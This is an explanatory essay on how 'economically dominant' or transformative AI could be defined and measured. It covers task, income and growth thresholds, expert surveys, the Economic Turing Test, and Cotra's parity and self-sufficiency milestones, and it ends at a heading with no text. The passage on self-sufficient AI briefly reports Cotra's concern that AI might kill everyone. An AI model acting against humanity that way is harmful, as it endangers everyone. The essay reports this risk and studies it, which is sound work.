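# Economically dominant AI: what the term could mean and how it would be measured

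## What "dominant" could mean, and the economic terms needed

Economically dominant AI is artificial intelligence that accounts for the main part of an economy's work, output, income or control. People have not agreed on which of these quantities matters or how large a share would make AI dominant, so a claim that AI dominates an economy means little unless its author specifies both.

The choice of test matters because the same economy can pass one and fail another. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths for the United States up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. On the most extreme path, growth reaches 15 percent a year, against 2 percent without AI, and owners of capital receive 55 cents of each dollar of income, up from 40. But AI performs slightly under half of today's cognitive work, meaning the work of managers,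 professionals, sales staff and office staff, and none of the work of electricians or builders. AI therefore dominates this economy if the test is growth, but not if the test is share of work, most of which people still do.

Economists acknowledge that they have no standard definition of transformative AI, which is roughly AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), a research agenda from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, notes continuing debate over this term and related ones such as human-level AI. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount asking participants at a September 2025 conference to assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" exists, a phrase from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and to work out what follows. Chatterji, Rock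 and Talamàs (2025) start from the same image in *Transformative AI and Firms*. Assuming that such AI exists is a sensible way to get papers written, but it leaves open how anyone would recognise the resulting economy from its statistics.

In 2026 some 200 economists signed a statement on how little of AI's effects they can foresee. "We are driving in the fog," said Tom Cunningham of the research group METR, in The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*. Loose definitions make forecasting even harder. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of how long it will take to arrive. Two forecasters whose dates are years apart may therefore disagree only about what the term means.

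### What AI might dominate

"Dominant" could refer to AI's ability to do work. OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, uses this standard. Ability is the easiest measure to test in a laboratory but the least informative about the economy, since firms may leave a capable system unused. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, most of it without help, yet people still do most knowledge work without AI. AI then performs about 12 percent of the work across the whole economy.

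The amount of work AI does is therefore a separate quantity from the income that work earns. The income goes to the people and firms that own the models, the chips and the buildings, or that use AI to make something else. Official statistics count most of it as income from capital, together with the income from warehouses and oil rigs. The 55 cents on the extreme path also covers all income from capital. Korinek and colleagues have a single type of capital in their model and do not separate computing power from the rest, so we cannot conclude from it that AI itself earns more than half. Labour's share of income can also approach zero even though people keep some economic role, according to a result by the economist Pascual Restrepo that Agrawal and colleagues summarise.

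Control of decisions and assets is the last sense of "dominant" and the hardest to measure. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists credit, insurance pricing, hiring and the choice of products shown to shoppers as decisions in which algorithms already have a part. It argues that AI here becomes part of the institution rather than a tool the institution uses. Assets can be added up by price, but decisions have no prices, and a simple count would give far more weight to a shop's software that ranks a million products a day than to a bank's few hundred loan approvals. "Control" could also mean either that AI systems decide or that a few people decide because they own the AI systems. Agrawal and colleagues raise the question of ownership when discussing work by Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig. If AI made central planning efficient, they write, who controls the AI would become the central question of political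 economy.

### Tasks, output and income

A task is a type of work, such as reviewing a contract, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the Korinek model, uses a nurse as its standard example. Nurses draw blood, chart patients' vital signs and order supplies, among other tasks. The bundle changes over time. Hardly any nurses keep paper charts now, and none monitored patients remotely thirty years ago. A task instance is one performance of a task, such as filling in one patient's chart. The distinction matters because AI spreads instance by instance. For example, only some hospitals use AI for charting.

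Automation means that AI does a task itself, and augmentation means that it helps a person do the task better or faster. For the nurse, AI might automate ordering supplies and augment drafting discharge instructions, while the nurse would still bathe patients. The White House (2024) pointed out in its annual economic report that automating a task need not reduce employment. A cheaper production step can raise demand for the product, and people are needed to build and maintain the machines.

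Statisticians measure output by value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. A bakery that sells $1,000 of bread and buys $400 of flour and power has added $600. Summing value added over all firms gives gross domestic product (GDP) without counting the flour twice. GDP mostly leaves out what people get free of charge. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz finding that GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services.

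The same total can also be counted as income, which is split between workers and owners of capital. The labour share is the fraction that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. In the United States the labour share is about 60%. Wages can rise even as the labour share falls, if the economy grows enough. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, therefore treat output growth, wage growth and the labour share as three separate effects.

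Output can grow because people work more, because they have more capital to work with, or because they get more from the same labour and capital. Economists call the last of these growth in total factor productivity (TFP), and the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a key driver of long-run growth. Measuring TFP alone would understate AI's contribution to output, because it leaves out the additional capital that AI draws in. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI raises TFP by about 3 percent by 2030 and GDP by about 8 percent, and most of the difference comes from that capital.

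Nominal output values what is produced at current prices, while real output values it at the prices of a base period. The two stay fairly close over a few years for most industries, but they can diverge widely for a technology whose price collapses.

### A town with five tasks

In a hypothetical town, the whole economy consists of five tasks. Before AI arrives, people do all of them without equipment or materials, and each service costs exactly the wages that go into it.

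| Task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly pay | Who does it once AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 100 | $20 | $2,000 | AI |
| Answering customers | 200 | $15 | $3,000 | AI |
| Drafting letters | 100 | $20 | $2,000 | AI |
| Nursing | 350 | $30 | $10,500 | People |
| Roofing | 250 | $30 | $7,500 | People |
| Total | 1,000 | | $25,000 | |

AI then takes over every instance of the first three tasks. Its share of the work is 60 percent counted by tasks (three of five), 40 percent counted by hours (400 of 1,000), and 28 percent counted in dollars at the old wages ($7,000 of $25,000). All three figures are correct. The hours are those that people would have needed, because if we counted AI's own running time, a system that drafts a letter in four seconds would seem to do almost nothing. Korinek and colleagues use the dollar count and weight each task by its share of all pay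 in 2024, which stops a long list of trivial tasks from looking like a large part of the economy.

Now suppose that AI does its three tasks for a tenth of the old price and the townspeople buy the same services as before. They spend $700 a week on AI's work and $18,000 on nurses and roofers, so AI's share of current spending is below 4 percent. If the firm that supplies the AI pays $300 of its $700 to the power company, its own value added is $400, about 2 percent of the town's GDP.

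The labour share barely moves either. If the AI firm and the power company employ nobody, it falls from 100 percent to 96 percent, even though the town has lost 400 hours of paid work a week and total pay has dropped from $25,000 to $18,000.

Nominal output has fallen by a quarter, from $25,000 to $18,700, but real output, measured at the old prices, has not changed because the townspeople get every service they got before. The gap between nominal and real output widens if they respond to the low prices by ordering five times as much bookkeeping, customer service and letter-writing. AI's work then comes to $3,500 out of $21,500 at current prices, or 16 percent. At the old prices it comes to $35,000 out of $53,000, or 66 percent. Both percentages are correct, so whether AI accounts for a majority of output depends on which prices are used.

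This example uses an assumed figure for how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. In a real economy, that depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily spending and production shift between tasks when their relative costs change.

### A majority, the largest share, or indispensable

Even with the quantity fixed, "dominant" can mean three things. The simplest is more than half. A wiki entry titled *Economic Turing Test* attributes a similar test to Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, under which transformative AI has arrived once AI could pass for a human worker in 50 percent of jobs, weighted by money. This test measures ability, so AI could meet it before any firm had hired it.

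AI could also be the largest single contributor with much less than half of the total. In the town, AI does the largest share of the work by hours, with 40 percent against 35 for nurses and 25 for roofers. But if nurses and roofers are counted together as "people", AI comes second, 40 to 60. AI comes last of the three when the work is measured in dollars at the old wages. Such a ranking depends so heavily on the choice of categories that it is of little use unless they are fixed beforehand.

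Something could also be called dominant if the rest of the economy could not do without it. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and other machines, and by 100 percent without people, since machines cannot yet run a farm alone. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent because farming depends on people and machines working together. Indispensability alone is too weak a test of dominance, because many things can pass it at once, including machines, farmers and rain.

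Comparing the loss of AI with the loss of people fixes this. Cotra defines parity as the point at which a sector would lose more by removing its AI than by removing its people. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a similar milestone for a single occupation, the "Automated Coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such tests capture dependence, which shares of hours or dollars do not. In the town, for example, AI accounts for less than 4 percent of spending, but losing all bookkeeping might still halt business.

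Parity has to be estimated, and two careful people could estimate it differently, because nobody runs the experiment that would measure it. No sector will dismiss all its workers to find out, and a brief AI outage shows only how a firm copes before it has had time to hire anyone.

One of the highest thresholds that use a share comes from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. His *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023) separates general purpose technologies, such as electricity and the digital computer, from revolutionary ones, which change the nature of production itself. AI would be revolutionary if it replaced human labour in most domains, and the closest historical parallels would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed definitions of transformative AI, gives Garfinkel's benchmark as "near-complete automation". It notes that surveys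 often use a similar threshold and ask when AI will be as good as people at some percentage of tasks, usually between 80 and 100. The survey threshold is easier to meet, since it depends on what AI can do and not on whether people have stopped doing it.

AI as widespread and as hard to give up as electricity would not meet this standard. The extreme path of Korinek and colleagues would not meet it either, despite its 15 percent growth. The benchmark describes the end of a revolution well but is little help in noticing one halfway through, and Garfinkel himself reads history as showing that general purpose technologies transform economies gradually and unevenly. "Near-complete" also doesn't specify the unit of measurement, such as tasks or spending. If AI took over roofing in the town as well, at a tenth of the old price, and everyone bought the original quantities, it would do 80 percent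 of the tasks, but 88 cents of every dollar the town spends would go to nurses.

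## Definitions based on what AI can do

The best-known threshold for AI's ability comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, uses a similar definition.

### The wording of the OpenAI Charter

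OpenAI did not specify whether "most" in the Charter's definition is measured by number of tasks, hours or pay, though the words "economically valuable" suggest pay. In the town with five tasks, AI would meet the definition by number of tasks but not by hours or pay. Counting tasks is the weakest choice, because anyone can change the result by splitting one task into two, such as dividing letter-writing into complaints and invoices.

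The Charter does not exclude physical work, but some other definitions do. METR's *AGI*, an overview of the term, reserves the term for AI that can take over almost all non-physical work at "an expert level", including complex projects that last months. In the town, leaving out nursing and roofing as physical work raises the share of work that AI can do to 100 percent.

METR's phrase "expert level" also specifies whom AI has to outperform, which the Charter leaves open. A system might do better than the average bookkeeper but worse than a good one. METR describes a 2023 Google DeepMind framework that accounts for such differences in skill by grading AI on five levels, from matching unskilled people to outperforming all skilled ones.

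Whether AI outperforms people can also depend on cost. Suppose a system keeps books more accurately than any person but costs $90 an hour to run, in a town where bookkeepers earn $20 an hour. The system outperforms people if only quality counts, but no shop there would buy it.

The list of work can also change as AI learns to do it. Say the people AI displaced in the town spend their 400 free hours a week on a new service, such as tutoring, at $20 an hour. This adds $8,000 to the original $25,000 of weekly work. AI's share falls from 28 percent to 21 percent at the old wages, although AI can still do everything it could before. With a list fixed at some date, AI's share can only rise as AI improves, which makes progress easy to track. After enough years, though, the list no longer describes the economy. A list that grows stays relevant, but AI might never reach "most" of it if people keep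 finding new things to do for one another.

In a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann put the share of code written by the company's Claude models at about 95 percent. He added that another way to describe this was that the company wrote 10 or 20 times as much code. Together, these figures imply that people were still writing between half as much code as before and the same amount. Anthropic was not slowing its hiring either.

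People already disagree over whether AI has met the Charter's definition. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, because the model could not yet do some useful mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. But a system could fail at that task and still outperform people at most work, so the example would count against Ball's claim only if we could estimate how much other work is like it.

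The definition once had a practical use, because OpenAI made a promise in the Charter that depended on what counted as AGI. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI. It also drops the promise to stop competing, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman writes instead about society coming to terms with "each successive level of AI capability", which implies a series of steps with no single endpoint. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company has not withdrawn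 the 2018 definition, but the new statement attaches no commitment to that definition.

### Every task and every occupation

A definition can avoid disputes about what counts as "most" tasks by requiring AI to be able to do every task, since its share is then 100 percent whether we count tasks, hours or pay. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, journal version 2025) uses this approach in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

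The survey had two definitions. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, the survey told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Both definitions therefore concern ability and include cost. They are also very hard to meet, since a single task that machines can't do better and more cheaply can delay the milestone, however little anyone earns from it.

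Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the two questions to different respondents. The question about tasks was answered by 1,714 people, and the one about occupations by 774. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50 percent. They had asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

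| Survey | 50% chance that AI can do every task | 50% chance that AI can do every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The respondents put full automation of labour roughly 70 years later than high-level machine intelligence. This is strange, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation, whether we think of an occupation as one large task or as a bundle of smaller ones. Full automation of labour should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence.

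Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why, but they mention two differences in the questionnaire that might have mattered. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to forecast when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have brought the hard parts of those jobs to mind.

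In *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a former employee of AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, considers more possible explanations. Respondents may have pictured tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work. They may have thought of tasks as narrow and well specified, and of jobs as having vague responsibilities. Or they may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and instead forecast when firms would actually replace people. The essay finds none fully satisfactory but leans towards differences in what people imagine a "task" to be.

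Respondents could easily have misread the survey's question about full automation of labour as asking about adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, whereas the survey asked only about capability. If respondents did misread the question, they were predicting that employers would keep hiring people for more than half a century after machines could do every job better and more cheaply.

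Chance differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain the gap, because the assignment was random and the gap appeared in all three surveys. In 2023, the wording or order of the questions moved the median by 69 years, while a year of rapid AI progress that included the launch of ChatGPT moved the forecast for tasks by 13 years. Smaller changes to the questions also made a difference, as respondents who named the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

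This makes 2047, the figure most people quote, a poor estimate of when AI will be able to do all work. The year 2116 is no better, because it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Half the respondents usually gave probabilities for no more than 50 years ahead. One analysis combined the two sets of answers and arrived at 2073. I would not put much weight on that either, as averaging two answers doesn't help if respondents understood the questions differently.

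Changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative, and both median forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Respondents gave a 10 percent chance that AI will be able to do every task by 2027 and the same chance that it will be able to do every occupation by 2037, a much smaller gap than the one between the medians.

Newer data on the same questions are hard to find. AI Impacts had a fourth survey under way when the essay on the gap appeared, but in early 2026 the review of AGI forecasts still treated the 2023 round as the latest large expert survey. More recent surveys ask about narrower milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, superforecasters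 (people with strong records of prediction) answered 2028, and the public answered 2037. METR's benchmark will show which group was right, but it covers only software.

### The Economic Turing Test

In an interview, Mann uses the Economic Turing Test to define transformative AI, a term Mann prefers to AGI. In this test, which Mann did not invent, an employer contracts an agent for a particular job for one to three months and then decides whether to hire it. If the employer decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, AI has passed the test for that role.

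To extend the definition from one role to an economy, Mann suggests using a "market basket" of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. The threshold of 50 percent, measured by money, applies to this basket, though Mann thinks the exact percentage does not matter much.

Here is a hypothetical basket of 100 workers.

| Job | Workers | Annual pay each | Total pay | Would the employer hire the AI? |
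|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 15 | $140,000 | $2,100,000 | Yes |
| Accountant | 20 | $80,000 | $1,600,000 | Yes |
| Cook | 40 | $32,000 | $1,280,000 | No |
| Care aide | 25 | $36,000 | $900,000 | No |
| Total | 100 | | $5,880,000 | |

AI passes the test for jobs that account for $3.7 million of the $5.88 million, or 63 percent, so this economy has transformative AI. Only 35 of the 100 workers hold those jobs. Weighting by money gives more credit to AI that can do highly paid office work, which is reasonable for a test of economic importance but a poor measure of how many people AI could replace.

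AI can also change the weights by affecting wages. Suppose competition from AI halves the pay of developers and accountants. Their jobs would then account for $1.85 million out of $4.03 million, or 46 percent, and AI would no longer meet the threshold even though it is no less capable. Anyone who runs this test should therefore use weights from a year before AI affected wages, or at least publish the results under both the old and current weights.

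Mann's version settles several things that the Charter leaves open. It uses money as the unit, compares the machine with the person the employer could otherwise have hired, and includes cost because employers care about it when they hire. The test is harder to apply to physical work. An employer might not notice that a remote accountant is a machine but would surely notice with a cook, so for many jobs we would have to tell the employer and ask whether they want to keep the machine.

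A bigger weakness is that the test counts each job in full or not at all. AI that did 90 percent of the work in all four jobs but always needed a person for the rest would score zero, because no employer would hire it as a replacement. Yet employers could reorganise the work so that one accountant did what ten did before. The test would miss an economy in which AI did most of the work in this way.

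Mann expects very large effects on GDP and employment once AI crosses the threshold, but not immediately, because institutions are slow to change.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working, rather than by lists of tasks or jobs. AI reaches adequacy when output would no longer fall to zero, parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

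These invented figures show how a sector might pass through the thresholds. Output with people and AI together is set at 100 in each row.

| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Parity | 100 | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 104 | 10 |

A sector can reach parity and still depend heavily on people. In the third row, AI matters more than people do, but the sector would still lose 65 percent of its output without people. Cotra expects people to remain better than AI at many important parts of the work when a sector first reaches parity. Supremacy is a much stronger condition. Cotra's example is chess, where a person working with a program today can do no better than defer to it on every move.

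Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and AI production, two sectors that are likely to set the pace for all the others. AI production includes everything needed to make and run AI systems, from chip factories and the machines inside them to power plants.

Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and would not be totally shocked to learn that it already has. Cotra's best guess is that if every human researcher stopped work today, the AI agents would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks, though tens of thousands of agents producing dreadful code might advance the field a little over years. Parity could come a couple of years after adequacy. The field would then effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and supremacy might take only one more year. Cotra's median dates for parity are early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032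 in AI production.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also uses Cotra's idea of parity, expects both somewhat later. Greenblatt's 2026 post for Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, gives a 30 percent probability of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and a median of early 2031. The median for AI production is late 2034, though this milestone also requires parity in everything relevant to winning wars. Greenblatt also changes the comparison slightly, asking whether a company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. This is easier to think about than having no AI at all because people remember 2020.

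Greenblatt had recently almost doubled an estimate of the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent. The main reason was that AI had started to complete software projects that would take people months or years, when it could cheaply check its own work. But most AI research requires expensive experiments and the judgement to choose good ones, and Greenblatt sees that judgement improving much more slowly. Greenblatt also calls these estimates unstable.

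Greenblatt defines full automation as the point at which firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5 percent. This is a much higher bar than parity, yet Greenblatt gives it a 26 percent chance of being met by the end of 2028, compared with 30 percent for parity. These estimates imply that if parity is reached by then, full automation very likely will be too.

Subtracting one milestone's median date from a later one's usually overstates the expected wait between them. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that outperforms top human experts at remote work are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the time between the two is about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up, which pushes back the median of the later milestone. Early parity would also suggest that progress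 is fast in general.

The milestones also do not have to arrive in a fixed order. In a reply to a reader of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt wrote that parity in production and war requires huge numbers of robots but not AI as capable as the best experts. If progress is slow, the robots may arrive before AI that capable.

### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post, Cotra proposed another milestone, the self-sufficient AI population, to replace arguments about AGI. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its own power grid, mine quartz for silicon, make chips and build places to put them. The milestone is close to adequacy for all of AI production, but also requires that production can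 keep growing.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because their AI is not good enough, and that better AI would make the existing bodies far more valuable. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. Human hands are full of touch sensors and heal when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying. Six years before the debate, Lee had written about small delivery robots that carried lunches around a university campus and seemed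 ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee could not identify any major technical breakthrough that had been missing.

Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, since it is profitable to automate work that limits the supply of chips. Cotra adds that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

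I find Lee's doubts about robots more convincing than the argument about lost knowledge, because Cotra's forecast already assumes that companies will automate chip-making step by step while the experts are still there to learn from. But Cotra also allows for a route that doesn't need humanoid robots, in which very intelligent AI invents a new, partly biological way of making things. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades.

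The debate also produced a more gradual measure, the number of people still needed to sustain AI. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number shrinks. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people, alongside millions of robots, might one day be enough. Lee thought not, because if a mine in Chile has one job that robots cannot do, someone has to be there to do it, and there are a great many such jobs in different places.

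Self-sufficiency and economic dominance can each occur without the other. If AI did most of the world's paid work but still depended on a few thousand technicians, it would dominate the economy by share of work without being self-sufficient. A self-sufficient chain of mines, factories and data centres might be a small part of a world economy in which people did most of the work. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone mainly because it relates to the risk that AI could kill everyone. AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself.

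### Unused ability and removals that nobody can observe

AI could have the ability to do a job long before it changes the economy. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, AI models had matched industry experts on GDPval, a test built from realistic job tasks, while their economic effects remained muted. Firms' delay in using the models may be part of the explanation, but Epoch AI attributes the gap to the test leaving out too much of what a job involves. This is a serious problem for any definition based on ability, because a test score alone doesn't show whether low economic impact means that firms are slow to adopt AI or that AI lacks the ability.

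The self-sufficiency definition addresses the first possibility by requiring deployment. If AI could run power plants but people still ran them, AI would not count as self-sufficient. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip-makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. Lee is less sure that chip factories would gain much, because they have probably already automated most of their routine work. The remaining workers do odd jobs, such as repairing a machine at night.

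Adequacy is as hard to observe as parity. Cotra admits that it will be hard to tell when AI research first reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. AI will be plainly useful by the time it reaches parity, but even the easier half of the parity comparison, how much a company would lose without AI, is very uncertain today.

Estimates of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, are uncertain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, collects several. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project settles on 2. If uplift is 1.04, taking AI away would reduce programmers' speed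 by about 4 percent. The reduction would be 50 percent if uplift is 2, and 75 percent if it is 4. These figures cover only coding, with AI that people use every day. The effect of removing all the people is even harder to estimate.

Forecasts of such milestones can therefore change substantially without anyone directly measuring the capability in question. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder, the project's version of parity with software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter.

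Researchers can get closer to something observable by returning to tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research work of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks in six categories and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, but outsiders can dispute them one at a time, which they can't do with a single guess about what would happen if everyone left. A simple average of the ratings would bring back the Charter's problem, because it would give a task that fills most of a researcher's week the same weight as one that takes ten minutes.

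## Definitions based on economic growth

Firms can leave capable AI unused, so some researchers define advanced AI by how much it changes the economy. Their usual term is transformative AI, which Karnofsky (2016) introduced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky compared its effects with those of the agricultural and industrial revolutions but gave no growth rate. Later writers gave growth rates that differ by a factor of about six.

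### From the Industrial Revolution to a growth rate

Karnofsky wanted a term that could cover AI lacking most human abilities if its effects were large enough. A system that only sped up one important branch of science might qualify.

Because the comparison with past revolutions requires so much judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. First, it could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives a comparable transition. Second, it could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. Third, it could drive the transition directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. The second condition measures what AI can do rather than how much the economy grows. Karnofsky acknowledged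 that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Most people who encountered the term "transformative AI" imagined too small a change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

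Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, proposed two levels of transformative AI. AI is transformative if it changes society as much as a single general purpose technology such as electricity did, and radically transformative if it changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They grade a change by how many areas of life it reaches, how basic those areas are, and how large and sudden it is. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed war between great powers suddenly and fundamentally but reached fewer areas of life than electricity. They treat irreversibility as essential. They expect breaks in the statistics of human progress only in extreme cases, so AI could be transformative in their sense without any obvious effect on GDP.

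Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people use it wherever that would be profitable (quoted in Kokotajlo, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*). World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so this means growth of about 30 percent a year.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list real output growth of at least 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the average since industrialisation began, among the proposed benchmarks for transformative AI. They doubt that any one indicator will have a sharp boundary. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy also considered growth of 30 percent a year.

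The comparison with the Industrial Revolution can also lead to a figure of about 30 percent a year. Historical estimates usually put growth in world output at a few tenths of a percent a year in the centuries before industrialisation, so growth has since risen about tenfold. Another tenfold rise would bring it to that level. But the first rise took well over a century, and the comparison alone doesn't show whether AI's effects would have to arrive faster. In a 2026 statement quoted by Forbes (2026), economists warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in a far shorter time, but they gave no growth rate.

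Two of the statement's organisers, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, had already helped to set a lower threshold in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025). According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average.

To compare this with the other thresholds, we have to convert TFP growth into output growth by adding the extra capital that higher productivity draws in. If capital grows as fast as output and earns 40 percent of income, then

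output growth = TFP growth + 0.4 × output growth,

so output growth is TFP growth divided by 0.6, leaving aside growth in the workforce. The result depends on which historical average we start from. TFP growth in the United States has recently been about 1 percent a year, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. It was around 2 percent in the decades after the Second World War, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study.

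| Threshold or comparison | Output growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| United States today | about 2% | 35 years |
| World today | about 3% | 23 years |
| United States with a boost like the 1990s IT boom | about 3% | 23 years |
| TFP growth at 3 to 5 times the recent 1% | 5% to 8% | 14 to 9 years |
| TFP growth at 3 to 5 times the post-war 2% | 10% to 17% | 7 to 4.5 years |
| Tenfold acceleration of world growth, or 30% a year | 30% | 2.6 years |

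The row for the IT boom gives a rough idea of how Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lower category might affect growth, since computers are a general purpose technology. The boom added about 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the late 1990s, which converts to about one percentage point of output growth.

The extreme path of Korinek and colleagues has growth of 15 percent. That would be well above the TFP threshold if we start from the recent average, but only half of Davidson's 30 percent.

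Another weakness of multiples is that they depend on the starting growth rate. Ten times the growth rate of the United States is 20 percent, not 30. Thresholds also need a minimum duration. Suppose AI made the whole economy 10 percent more productive over two years and then had no further effect. TFP would grow by 5 percent a year during that time, five times the recent average, but hardly anyone would compare the result to the Industrial Revolution.

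Paul Christiano uses growth to describe a related idea, how gradually AI transforms the world. In his definition, which Kokotajlo also discusses, a "slow takeoff" means that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown.

### Why full automation could raise growth so far

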